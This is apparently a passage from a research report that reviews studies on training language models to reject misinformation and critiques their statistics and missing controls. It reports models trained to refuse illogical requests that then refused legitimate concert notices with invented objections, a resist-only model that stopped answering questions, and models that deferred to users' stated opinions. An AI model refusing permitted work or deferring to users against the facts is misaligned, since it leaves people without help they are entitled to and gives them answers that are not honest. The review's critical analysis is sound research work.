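A transfer ratio based on rejection rates has the same weakness as the rates themselves. In the example with a ratio of 0.5, suppose false rejections of true political claims rose from 8% to 26%. H − F for political claims would then be 36 points both before training (44 − 8) and after it (62 − 26). If false rejections of true health claims stayed at 10%, H − F for health would rise by 36 points, so the transfer ratio calculated from H − F would be 0. A model that learned to reject everything would have a ratio near 1 if the ratio were calculated from rejection rates. Testers should therefore calculate it from H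 − F or d′.

The ratio also becomes meaningless when the training had little effect on its own topic. Kanaan and colleagues found that prebunking examples from other topics worked about as well as examples from the same topic. But the examples had no consistent benefit, so these similar results are not evidence of excellent transfer.

### Intervals, families and repeated runs

If a model rejects 76% of 200 independent claims, the 95% interval is approximately

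76% ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 200) = 76% ± 5.9 points,

or about 70 to 82%. A transfer ratio is much less certain than a single rate because it combines four of them. In the example with a gain of 4 points, an uncertainty of 6 points would be enough to make the true gain zero or negative.

Intervals for d′ are also wide. With 200 false and 200 true claims, the fall from 1.18 to 0.96 in the earlier example has an interval of about ±0.39 if the two models' replies are independent. The data would be compatible with no change but would rule out an improvement of more than about 0.2.

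Claims from one family are not independent, because a model that knows why the DNA myth is false will tend to reject it in every form. If each family contains m claims and the replies within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 families of four claims and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 2.5. The interval widens by the square root of that factor, from ±5.9 to ±9.4 points, and the 200 claims carry as much information as 80 independent ones. If the model always treats the four versions alike, the interval is ±11.8 points, the same as for 50 independent claims.

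The tester can use a bootstrap instead of estimating the correlation. It draws families at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original, then recalculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Each family's versions, matched true claims and replies from both models must stay together. This also works for d′, the AUC and the transfer ratio, and for repeated replies to the same claim. Kanaan and colleagues sampled five replies per item and grouped them this way.

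All these intervals describe one trained model. A model trained again on the same data, with a different random order or starting point, could behave differently, and adding test claims doesn't measure that variation. Suppose three runs reject 70%, 76% and 82% of the false claims. The standard deviation is 6 points, and with only three runs the 95% interval for the average is 76% ± 4.30 × 6/√3, or about ±15 points. Five runs with the same spread would reduce it to about ±7 points.

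The control also needs repeated runs, since its results can vary just as much. Kanaan and colleagues trained both their defended model and their control three times. In one comparison on Llama, the average reduction in harmful actions was 27 points, but the interval across runs included zero.

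## Evidence on new false claims and new topics

The most direct evidence comes from the immunisation experiments in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, where Raza and colleagues tested models on false claims that were absent from the training data and, in one run, on topics that were absent too. The trained models rejected most of the new claims, but several explanations fit the published figures. Two other studies, on drug names and on mathematics problems, tested narrower kinds of training but recorded things that the immunisation experiments did not, such as the reasons a model gave and how it treated legitimate requests.

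### The immunisation experiments

The 2025 version of the paper describes the group's first, small trial. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 500 fact-checked falsehoods with brief refutations. Human graders then judged its replies to 100 prompts that contained a false premise or were likely to bring out a misconception. The share of truthful replies rose from 60% to 78%, while accuracy on 100 general-knowledge questions fell only from 85% to 84%.

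The trial is weak evidence of transfer. Many of the 100 prompts differed from the training falsehoods, but the example printed in the paper, which asks whether COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips, is a training claim turned into a question. The truthful questions in the training mixture apparently came from TruthfulQA, so the model was also trained on questions that invite misconceptions. GPT-2 XL had no earlier instruction training, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer questions directly. With 100 prompts, the 18-point gain has a 95% interval of about ±13 points.

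The current version of the paper reports a larger experiment with four newer models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and a Phi-3 model. The training mixture contained 1,611 corrected false claims and 30,609 truthful question-answer pairs from SQuAD. On 200 held-out false claims, the average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B each gained 31.5 points, so Mistral-7B and the Phi-3 model must have gained about 29 points on average.

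The trained models probably did become more likely to reject new false claims. The gain is too large to be due to chance on 200 claims, and leaked claims are unlikely to explain all of it. No split by claim family is documented, so some test claims may be rewordings of trained ones. But if the models rejected 95% of reworded claims and had not improved on new ones, about 61% of the test claims would have to be rewordings for the models to reach 76.0% overall. That much overlap seems unlikely in a collection drawn from several fact-checkers, though a smaller overlap could still have inflated the gain.

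The agreement between the four models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they trained on the same mixture and answered the same test claims. A flaw in those materials would affect all four. For example, if the test claims share a style that true claims lack, all four models could reject them based on style.

Raza and colleagues also varied the dose of corrected falsehoods. The benefit levelled off above 10%, and a 20% dose lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects. The researchers report this loss as 1.9 percentage points in the text, but in their results table the 20% model scores 3.2 points below the untrained one. They cite these results in support of their recommended dose of 5 to 10%.

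The 5% dose here is a share of examples (1,611 of 32,220), whereas the proposal defines the dose as a share of tokens. The two shares can differ widely. If each corrected falsehood takes up 100 tokens and each truthful pair only 20, the falsehoods make up 21% of the tokens. If each truthful pair includes a Wikipedia passage and comes to 200 tokens, they make up 2.6%. A developer who copies the recommended dose therefore needs to know whether it is measured in examples or tokens.

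The plateau is also hard to interpret because changing the dose changes either the amount of truthful data or how often falsehoods are repeated. With a fixed set of 1,611 falsehoods, a 20% dose leaves room for only 6,444 truthful examples, and the lower MMLU score might be due to the missing truthful data. Keeping the total at 32,220 examples would instead take 6,444 falsehoods, but the whole corpus has only 1,847, so the researchers would have had to repeat them. Either way, a higher dose would add few new falsehoods, so the dosage results provide little evidence about whether a larger and more varied collection would improve transfer.

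### Training on health claims alone

In the run that tested new topics, the researchers trained a model only on health falsehoods. It rejected 84.2% of false claims about health, 68.5% about science and 61.8% about politics. They interpret this as pattern-level learning, meaning that the model learned what falsehoods have in common, not just which health claims are false.

These rates don't show how much carried over, because the paper gives no untrained rate for any single topic. The untrained rate averaged about 46% over all claims and models, but it may vary widely between topics. The table shows three invented sets of untrained rates, each averaging 46%. Each gain is the published result minus the invented untrained rate, and the transfer ratio is that gain divided by the gain in health.

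| Untrained rate in health, politics, science | Gain in health | Gain in politics | Gain in science | Transfer ratio, politics | Transfer ratio, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46%, 46%, 46% | 38.2 | 15.8 | 22.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 35%, 55%, 48% | 49.2 | 6.8 | 20.5 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 55%, 35%, 48% | 29.2 | 26.8 | 20.5 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The published figures are therefore compatible with both almost complete transfer to politics and very little. The third row is plausible because political claims often depend on a voting record or a budget figure that a small model doesn't know, whereas COVID-19 myths are famous and have been refuted thousands of times online. But PolitiFact rated some of the political claims "pants on fire", and an untrained model might reject many of those because they are absurd.

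The difference between science and politics may be due to chance. If each topic had about 67 test claims, a third of 200, the 6.7-point difference would have a 95% interval of about ±16 points. The topics also overlap. One prompt in the GPT-2 XL trial asks whether 5G spreads COVID-19, which could count as health or science, and a model trained on health myths may well have learned something directly relevant to it.

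Even a reliable difference between the topics might not be due to subject matter, because each topic's claims came from different fact-checkers: PolitiFact for politics, mainly Health Feedback for health, and Snopes and AFP Fact Check for science. Politicians' statements read differently from viral myths, so the model might do worse on politics because the wording is unfamiliar. Science myths on Snopes are closer in style to health myths, which could explain the higher score on science.

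Trained misinformation detectors give a reason to take this seriously, because these classifiers, which output only a label, can become very dependent on features of their training source. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the DeBERTa classifier got almost everything wrong when a vocabulary cue was linked to the opposite label in the test data. That experiment changed style, not topic, and DeBERTa is a small model with far less general knowledge than the immunised models. The result illustrates how much a shift between sources could matter, but it can't be used to estimate the effect on a language model that writes out a correction.

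#### The missing true claims

The larger problem is that the paper reports no rejection rate for true claims. A model that had only learned to reject statements, true or false, and answer questions would fit the training mixture. It would also reject political and scientific statements without any knowledge of politics or science.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of what the missing test might have found. This estimate assumes that the untrained model rejected 46% of false claims and 10% of true claims in each topic, and that the health-only training only lowered the model's threshold for rejecting claims. To reach the published rates for false claims, the trained model would then have to reject about 43% of true health claims, 24% of true science claims and 19% of true political claims. If its actual rejection rates for true claims were close to these figures, the model did not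 get better at telling true from false in any of the three topics, but if they stayed near 10%, it improved in all of them.

The different rejection rates for the three topics do not rule out a lower threshold for rejecting claims in general. A model can become more likely to reject any claim, true or false, and especially if it is about health. This would produce the same order as the published results, with a much higher rejection rate for health than for the other two topics, whose rates rose somewhat from where they started.

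"Pattern-level learning" is a reasonable description in a weak sense if the rates on untrained topics were anywhere near the average, because something other than memorised health facts must then have carried over from health to politics. But the pattern could be a rhetorical form, a typical fact-checker's phrasing, the statement format, or the mismatch between a claim and what the model knows, and the health-only run does not distinguish between these. Only learning to detect the mismatch would help a model reject a calmly worded new falsehood without also making it reject true claims. Raza and colleagues are cautious in places. They call their argument "primarily conceptual" and write that immunisation "must rely on pattern generalization", because no corpus can keep up with new falsehoods. The 2025 version also provides for a "booster" if the model falters on a new conspiracy theory, which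 would be unnecessary if transfer were complete.

A habit of rejecting statements would not explain the 12-point gain on TruthfulQA, because the benchmark consists of questions. It also covers misconceptions from many fields, so some of its content was probably new to the model. But Snopes covers popular misconceptions too, and some of the questions may concern myths from the training set. TruthfulQA also contains no true statements for the model to confirm, so a model that had become suspicious of everything users assert could still do well on it.

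MMLU is even less informative about false rejections. The model chooses one of four answers to an exam question and cannot respond that the question is false, so a model that rejected every true statement from a user could keep its score. A stable score does show that the model still has its general knowledge. If it wrongly rejected true claims after training, that would probably be because its way of responding had changed, not because it had lost knowledge.

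Anyone with the existing models could remove much of this uncertainty without further training by running the untrained versions on each topic separately, then running both the trained and untrained versions on a few hundred matched true claims. Separating topic from source would take more work because it would require collecting the claims again.

### Illogical requests about drugs

Chen, Gao and colleagues tested a much narrower skill in *When helpfulness backfires* (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2025). Many drugs, such as Tylenol (acetaminophen), have both a brand name and a generic name. The researchers told a model that a drug had new side effects under one name and asked it to write a note advising people to take the same drug under its other name. The request makes no sense, and the note would mislead patients.

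In earlier work by some of the same researchers, the models matched these brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they had the information needed to detect the problem. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests about common and rare drugs, and Llama3-8B complied with 47.

Some models did much better when the prompt gave them permission to refuse and reminded them to recall how the two names were related. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then refused 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained that the names referred to the same drug. GPT-4o-mini refused 31. Llama3-8B also refused far more often, but mostly without the correct explanation. Its refusals without that explanation rose from 1 in 50 to 33 in 50.

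The researchers then made training data from these prompted replies. For 50 drug pairs, in both directions, they collected a reply from each of three GPT models that had received both hints. They paired each reply with the original request, without the hints, which gave 300 examples. They trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on these examples, in effect teaching them to respond as if the hints were always there.

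The test used 100 cancer drugs that were not in the training data. It also covered three subjects unrelated to medicine: performers, writers and places with two names. One geography request was for a note telling travellers to go to New York City instead of the Big Apple, where there had been a disaster.

| Cancer-drug requests (out of 100) | GPT-4o-mini, untrained | GPT-4o-mini, trained | Llama3-8B, untrained | Llama3-8B, trained |
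|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 12 | 100 | 30 | 99 |
| Refused with the right reason | 5 | 79 | 0 | 70 |

Chen and colleagues describe the results in the other three domains as similar. The gains are much larger than in the immunisation experiments, with less than a fifth as many corrected examples. Llama3-8B, which was in both studies, reached 99% in this one but only about 82% on Raza and colleagues' held-out claims.

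The models' reasons matter as much as their refusals, because counting refusals alone would overstate how much either model understood. Llama3-8B went from no correct explanations to 70 after fine-tuning, whereas prompts with hints had mostly led it to refuse without explaining why. A model that had only learned to refuse would not explain that two drugs it had never trained on were equivalent. However, 21 of GPT-4o-mini's refusals and 29 of Llama3-8B's lacked the right reason.

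A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded the replies. Human reviewers agreed with 98% of its grades on 50 replies, but these all came from GPT-4o-mini, so the check doesn't show whether Claude graded Llama3-8B's explanations equally well. The published results come from one selected training run per model.

#### Refusing legitimate requests

The researchers also tested whether training had made the models refuse too readily. They wrote 20 requests that a model should fulfil, asking for notices of real drug recalls, cancelled concerts and government bans on products. After training, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 of the 20 and Llama3-8B fulfilled 12. Chen and colleagues nevertheless state that the training "did not lead to over-rejection", arguing that the models still largely complied and gave reasonable explanations when they did not.

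The untrained models' results make that conclusion hard to accept. The item-by-item results list 21 requests, one more than the published count. Before training, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled all 21 and Llama3-8B fulfilled 17.

| Legitimate requests refused | GPT-4o-mini, untrained | GPT-4o-mini, trained | Llama3-8B, untrained | Llama3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug recalls (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
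| Cancelled concerts (5) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Banned products (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All nine additional refusals are about concerts. In four of the five requests, one singer has cancelled and the user wants to announce another, such as Selena Gomez in place of Miley Cyrus. Both trained models refused all four. These requests resemble the training examples, in which one thing is no longer suitable and the user wants to recommend another. But here the two singers are different people, so the recommendation makes sense.

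After training, GPT-4o-mini told the user that the Selena Gomez request had a logical flaw, because replacing a performer takes planning and agreement. Chen and colleagues call this sort of explanation reasonable, but someone who asks for such a note has presumably already arranged the replacement. The reply about the Big Apple opened with the same words about a logical flaw, and in that case the objection was right. The model may have learned to open with an objection whenever a request has the same form as those in training, and then to give the most plausible reason it can find.

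The refusal of the fifth concert request is even harder to defend. The user wanted a note saying only that Lady Gaga's concert that night was cancelled. After training, GPT-4o-mini refused to write it, although nothing in the request was illogical.

The form of the request doesn't fully explain the results, since the notices about banned products also recommend an alternative. One suggests Norton or McAfee to users of Kaspersky's antivirus software. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled all six requests for these notices both before and after training, and Llama3-8B refused the same four both times.

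Both models became much better at separating illogical requests from legitimate ones, as measured by the difference between their refusal rates for the two. After training, GPT-4o-mini refused all the cancer-drug requests and 24% of the legitimate ones, so its difference rose from 12 to 76 percentage points. Llama3-8B's difference rose from 11 to 61 points.

But drug recalls are too easy as controls because they don't ask anyone to switch products. Ten of the legitimate requests do recommend a substitute, so they match the illogical ones more closely. On these ten, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from none to four, and the difference between its refusal rates for illogical and legitimate requests rose from 12 to 60 points. Llama3-8B's refusals rose from four to eight, and its difference rose from −10 to 19 points. With these controls, Llama3-8B's gain is 29 points instead of 50. Ten requests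 are too few for a precise estimate, and none of them is about drugs.

The published figures for the trained models, 5 and 8 refusals out of 20, are also imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-4o-mini's false rejection rate of 25% runs from about 11 to 47%. This leaves the size of the problem uncertain, but it hardly supports a claim that there is no problem.

#### Why this transfer was easier

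Every illogical request in Chen and colleagues' study has the same structure and the same flaw, whereas the false statements in ordinary misinformation have little in common apart from being false. In each request, the user refers to one drug, singer or city by two names and treats them as two different things. Changing the subject from drugs to writers changes only the names, so a model that learned to check whether two names refer to the same thing could apply that check throughout the test.

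Training also didn't need to teach the models any new facts. They could already match the names of the common drugs, and most of the singers, writers and places in such a test are probably well known too. The 300 examples only had to make the models use this knowledge when a user's request conflicted with it. This is a favourable case for the knowledge check described earlier in the report, because the models can already tell good requests from bad ones. A model may lack the knowledge to judge an obscure claim about a state budget, and learning to use what it knows would not help there.

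The correct explanations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same reason is correct for every item. All the training replies point out that the two names mean the same drug, and every reply in the cancer-drug test should do the same. A model that always said this would have received full marks without checking whether it was true. The concert replies suggest that the models do not always say it, since GPT-4o-mini did not claim that Miley Cyrus and Selena Gomez were the same person. But the test included no pairs of different drugs, the case in which a model would be most likely to claim wrongly that they were the same.

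A tester could close this gap with requests such as "Write a note telling people to take Tylenol instead of Advil." Both are painkillers, but Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen and Advil is a brand of ibuprofen. A model might reasonably be careful with this request, for example by asking for evidence of the side effects. But if it replied that Advil and Tylenol are the same drug, it would be repeating a response from its training without checking the names.

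### Corrections in mathematics problems

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, trained a model to correct errors that a user had introduced into a mathematics problem. They gave the model a question and equations meant to help solve it. In the misinformed version, the equations contained mistakes of the kind people make, such as a wrong number, a wrong operation or two swapped quantities.

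The researchers measured accuracy only on questions that the untrained model could answer without the wrong equations, so a fall in accuracy shows that the equations misled the model. Across eight untrained models, the wrong equations reduced accuracy by 13 to 66% in relative terms.

In a preliminary experiment with three smaller Llama models, the researchers inserted a correction at different points in the model's reasoning. Correcting the equations in the first step worked best. Later corrections helped less and could make the smallest model do worse, probably because it had already built on the error. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the reply starts by naming the wrong equations and giving the right ones.

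| GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy without wrong equations | Accuracy with wrong equations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.03% | 85.64% |
| Untrained, told to correct errors | 96.13% | 88.21% |
| Fine-tuned | 95.31% | 95.11% |
| Fine-tuned and told to correct errors | 95.71% | 95.68% |

Fine-tuning the model and instructing it to correct errors raised the paper's reported accuracy on questions with wrong equations from 85.64% to 95.68%. Fine-tuning alone reached 95.11%, so almost all the gain comes from the training. The training also lowered accuracy on questions without wrong equations by 2 to 3 points. The reported drop of only 0.03% from misinformation is measured against this lower accuracy. The trained model's accuracy with misinformation is a little over 2 points below the untrained model's 98.03% without it.

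The corrections are stronger evidence than the final answers. The right equation depends on the question, so a model can't produce it as a stock phrase like "This is false." With both the training and the instruction, the model tried to correct the equations in every case, and 80.37% of its corrections were accurate. In the remaining fifth, it left some errors in place or introduced new ones. Its final answers were right more often than its corrections, so it must sometimes have solved the problem despite a bad correction.

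The 400 test questions came from the same four collections as the training examples: MathQA, MATH, GSM8K and MetaMath. Feng and colleagues describe the training examples only as separate from the test set. That rules out identical questions, but MetaMath consists largely of rewritten questions from MATH and GSM8K. Unless the researchers grouped questions by origin, a GSM8K question in the test could have a reworded version in the training data. The test questions are best seen as new examples of a familiar task, and the test did not measure transfer to another subject.

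The study also has a gap like the missing true claims, because it doesn't report how often the model changes correct equations. Every training example begins by declaring that the user's equations are wrong, so the model may have learned to do this whatever the equations are. Feng and colleagues report that it makes corrections on 100% of the questions where the equations really are wrong. The small loss of accuracy on the other questions could be an early sign that the model has learned this habit, or it could be an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning. A tester could find out by supplying correct equations and counting how many the model changes.

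## Evidence on new rhetorical forms

A model trained to reject "COVID-19 vaccines can rewrite human DNA" as a plain statement may still go along with the claim when a user asks a question that assumes it or cites a study for it. The same fact refutes the claim in every form, but the model has to apply that fact differently.

| Form | The DNA claim in this form | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
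| Presupposition | "Which genes do the COVID-19 vaccines change?" | Notice a claim that nobody has asked it to judge |
| Fallacious argument | "Millions of people say COVID-19 vaccines rewrite DNA, so it must be true." | Judge the conclusion separately from the bad reason |
| Fabricated citation | "A trial at Oslo University found that COVID-19 vaccines rewrite DNA." | Weigh what it knows against a source that it may be unable to look up |
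| User's opinion | "I'm a nurse, and I'm convinced that COVID-19 vaccines rewrite DNA. Do you agree?" | Give the same verdict as it would to someone with no stated view |
| Repeated pressure | "You're wrong, and I've told you twice that they rewrite DNA. Are you sure?" | Keep its answer unless the user offers a good reason to change it |

A shortcut that works on plain statements can fail on any of these. For example, a model that has learned only to reject statements and answer questions would try to name the genes. Fallacious arguments can cause the opposite error, because people also give bad reasons for true claims. A model that treats every appeal to popularity as a sign of falsehood would reject "Everyone knows that smoking causes cancer."

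### How much form matters without corrective training

In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) collected 216 false claims from real chatbot conversations and social media, and had GPT-4 write two queries about each claim in each of five forms. One form asks directly whether the claim is true. The other four take it for granted. One states the claim as a premise, one presupposes it without stating it, one tells a personal story around it, and one adds context that seems to support it. The researchers checked every query by hand.

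Questions that presuppose a false claim, such as "How far should you live from 5g towers in order to avoid radiation?", misled the models most. The models reinforced the claim in about 60% of their replies to these questions, but did much better when asked about the claim directly. Across all the implicit forms, including real queries from people, Llama-3.1-70B reinforced the false claim in 57% of its replies, GPT-4 in 37.3% and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models tested, in 25.8%.

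These figures may overstate how often the models endorsed the falsehoods. The grading instructions gave the same lowest score to replies that endorsed the claim and replies that ignored it and dealt with another part of the request. The researchers also cut most replies off at 256 tokens, so they would have missed any later correction. But when a user asks about a safe distance, a reply that gives advice on distances still confirms the false belief, even if it never mentions harmful radiation.

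Missing knowledge explains only part of the problem. Guo, Xu and Ritter also gave the models a multiple-choice quiz on the 216 false claims and 216 matching true ones, asking both "Is this true?" and "Is this false?" so that a habit of answering yes would not help. Llama-3.1-70B got 81.8% right. Half the questions were about true claims, so even if all its errors were on the false ones, it got at most 36% of those wrong, yet it reinforced a falsehood in 57% of its replies. But in the three models for which the researchers measured uncertainty, replies were worse on claims that the model was less sure about (correlations of −0.47 to −0.55).

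A simple prompt recovered some of the loss. The model first classified whether the query contained misinformation, and if it did, a warning was added to the system prompt. This improved GPT-4's performance by 13.4%, and giving it search results improved it by 15.7%. The researchers also tested both methods on questions with true premises and report that performance stayed reasonable. More than half of the replies to false premises still got one of the two lowest scores.

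#### Medical falsehoods in different wrappings

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) varied the rhetoric around medical falsehoods in a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the design. Twenty models answered more than 3.4 million prompts, although the press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and over a million prompts. The prompts used three collections of text: hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation, 140 health myths from public forums, and invented cases that doctors had validated. Each text appeared with one neutral prompt and with ten prompts built on named fallacies, such as appeal to popularity or circular reasoning.

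Most of the fallacies reduced the models' acceptance of falsehoods or made little difference. With neutral prompts, the models accepted 32% of the falsehoods, according to Science-Based Medicine. A remark that many people supported the statement cut acceptance to about one in eight. Only two framings raised acceptance overall. An endorsement by a senior clinician raised it to 35%, and a warning that ignoring the statement could have serious consequences raised it to 34%.

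The increases are small enough that the wording of the prompts could explain them. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine prints, the neutral prompt asks whether the recommendation contains anything medically incorrect, while the authority prompt asks whether the model considers the statement medically correct. A model that is slightly inclined to answer yes would therefore reject more falsehoods with the neutral prompt and accept more with the authority prompt, even if the clinician's endorsement had no effect.

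The large fall under appeal to popularity is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show better judgement either, because all the prompts contained misinformation, as HealthExec notes. Testing judgement would also require true recommendations with the same fallacies attached.

The differences between the collections were much larger than those between most framings. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted 46.1% of the falsehoods in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. The formal clinical style of the notes probably contributes to this gap, but the claims themselves may also have differed. Science-Based Medicine describes the two collections as the same claims in different styles, whereas HealthManagement describes a design in which the claims were different. In that design, the Reddit posts contained myths already in circulation, such as a recommendation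 for rectal garlic, while the discharge notes contained new and plausible advice, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. Measuring the effect of style would require testing the same claims in both formats.

The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that models further trained on medical text were consistently worse than general models at rejecting misinformation. According to Science-Based Medicine, Omar's group suggests a form of training called model immunisation as a remedy, but the group's study compared existing models and did not test it.

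Rhetorical form may matter less for newer models, at least when the myths are famous. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths, with two kinds of user, one of them a convinced believer. All three models rejected the myths every time. The main difference was that the believer got answers that were harder to read. The study covered few falsehoods, all of them widely debunked, so it doesn't show whether the same models would reject an obscure claim.

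### Training on questions with false premises

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, trained models to object to questions with false premises, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" Large models of the time usually answered correctly when asked about the premise directly. GPT-3, for instance, correctly answered that tigers don't lay eggs, but when asked to compare tiger eggs with chicken eggs, it said that tiger eggs were larger. The researchers concluded that the models had the knowledge and needed training to use it.

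Twenty people wrote 2,365 questions with false premises. They edited each one as little as possible to make the premise true, for example by changing "List a software that is developed by Edison" to the same request about Bill Gates. The model learned to begin its reply with "tricky question" or "true question" and then to explain the error or give the answer. The table shows the results for MACAW-11B, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. "Replay" means the researchers mixed ordinary questions into the training.

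| Training | False premises caught | Ordinary questions wrongly called tricky | Edited true-premise questions wrongly called tricky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0% | about 1% |
| 1,187 question pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | about 15% |
| The same, with replay | 85.6% | 1.4% | about 12% |

The last column follows from the precision and recall that Hu and colleagues report. They emphasise the 1.4%, which shows that replay stops the model from objecting to ordinary questions. With a smaller training set of 256 pairs, replay cut the rate of wrong objections to ordinary questions from 23.9% to 1.8%. But replay hardly helped with true-premise questions that closely resemble the false ones, and those are the better test of whether the model has checked the premise.

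Training and test questions had the same form, and the researchers split them at random. The experiment therefore shows transfer to new false premises, not to a new form. One printed example suggests some transfer to a new form. Before training, MACAW answered "Yes" to the direct question "Do tigers lay eggs?", and afterwards it said that they do not. Corrective fine-tuning needs transfer in the opposite direction, from plain claims to presuppositions, and a single example can't establish either. The premises are also absurd, whereas real misinformation is often plausible.

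More recently, Guo, Xu and Ritter tested Tulu 3, an open model whose training data included false-premise questions. It identified and corrected implicit falsehoods over 12% more often than Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. The test included personal stories and supporting context, so some of the gain may reflect transfer to other rhetorical forms. But although the two models share a base model, they differ in all of their later training, including safety training. Measuring how much the false-premise questions contributed would require comparing Tulu 3 with a copy trained without them.

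The immunised models' gain on TruthfulQA is some evidence that training on statements can carry over to questions. But many of the claims also differed from those in training, and a question can invite a misconception without presupposing it. For example, "What happens if you swallow chewing gum?" contains no false premise.

### Training against users' opinions

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tried to stop models from agreeing with whatever the user believed. They built training claims from 17 language datasets, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented user with a name, an age and a professorship agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the model then had to choose "Agree" or "Disagree". The user's opinion was unrelated to whether the claim was true, so the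 model could not do well by always siding with the user or always contradicting them.

The researchers tested the trained models on two new kinds of claim. The first were opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where there is no agreed answer. The models matched the user's view on these 4.7 to 10 percentage points less often than before training. The second were false sums such as "1 + 1 = 956446". Before training, the models rejected these when the user gave no opinion, but mostly accepted them when a user claiming to be a mathematics professor agreed with them. After training, the larger models rejected almost all of them.

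By contrast, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was too small to know which training claims were true. They had tried to prevent this problem by removing claims that a model got wrong when no user opinion was present. One 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically without this filter but scored almost perfectly with it. This supports the earlier argument that training on claims a model can't judge pushes it towards some rule other than checking facts. Developers of corrective fine-tuning could apply the same filter, but it would remove the myths that the model most needs to unlearn.

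Like the drug-name study, this one tested the model on a new subject in the same rhetorical form as the training data. In both training and testing, the user gives a name and a profession, states an opinion and asks the model to pick one of two options. All the sums in the test were false, so it could not detect a model that had merely learned to contradict users.

### Training against repeated pressure

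Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, measured the side effect that Wei's sums could not reveal. They had two small models argue about trivia questions for up to four turns, using logic, emotion or claims of credibility to persuade each other. The models produced several replies at each turn, and the researchers scored each one by how many correct answers it contained or led to. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

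The first of three versions was trained only on examples in which the model should resist a wrong answer, the second only on examples in which it should accept a right one, and the third on an equal mix. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns show results on new debates of the kind used in training.

| Training | Adopts misinformation after several rounds | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Keeps a right answer when challenged | Accepts a right answer after giving a wrong one |
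|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1%, then 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9%, then 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2%, then 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2%, then 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The resist-only version adopted the least misinformation, but it almost never accepted a correction and was no better than the untrained model at keeping a right answer in the debates. In some runs it had learned to refuse to answer questions at all, which lowers the misinformation rate without improving judgement. The balanced version adopted slightly more misinformation than the resist-only version but was better than the untrained model on every measure in the table.

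The "Are you sure?" test comes closest to testing a new rhetorical form. In the training debates, the other side usually proposed an answer and argued for it, whereas in this test the user only expresses doubt and asks for a final answer. The balanced model also resisted this challenge, but the questions came from the same trivia collection as the training questions. The misinformation test used questions from other collections but kept the familiar form, in which an opponent argues for a wrong answer over several turns.

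The balanced training helped least on TruthfulQA, the closest of those collections to real misinformation. The rate at which the model adopted misinformation fell from 38.5% to 27.5%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs. On one set of ordinary factual questions, it fell from 76.0% to 9.6%. Resistance learned from trivia may therefore carry over less well to popular misconceptions, although the starting rate on TruthfulQA was also much lower.

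Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined why a balanced 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict its decision in about 96% of cases. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to compare the two answers and choose the more plausible one, which is close to the knowledge check that corrective fine-tuning aims for. It has the same weakness, since the model would accept a falsehood that it finds more plausible than the truth.

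### Recognising a fallacy and rejecting a claim

A model that could recognise the form of a bad argument in any subject might be able to use that skill against new misinformation. Researchers have tested this skill with classifiers that name the fallacy in a text. Jin and colleagues released two datasets for this purpose in 2022. According to *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024), LOGIC has 2,449 examples, mostly from quiz websites, and LogicClimate has 1,079 from climate news articles. Jin's group also built a classifier that gave more weight to an argument's structure than to its content words, so that it would depend less on the topic.

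*Case-Based Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies* (2023) used the pair as a transfer test. Its classifier, which compares each new argument with similar past ones, was trained only on the general examples and then tested on climate arguments with the same fallacy types. Because only the topic changes, success would show that the classifier can recognise a familiar fallacy in unfamiliar material, but not that it can recognise a fallacy missing from its training.

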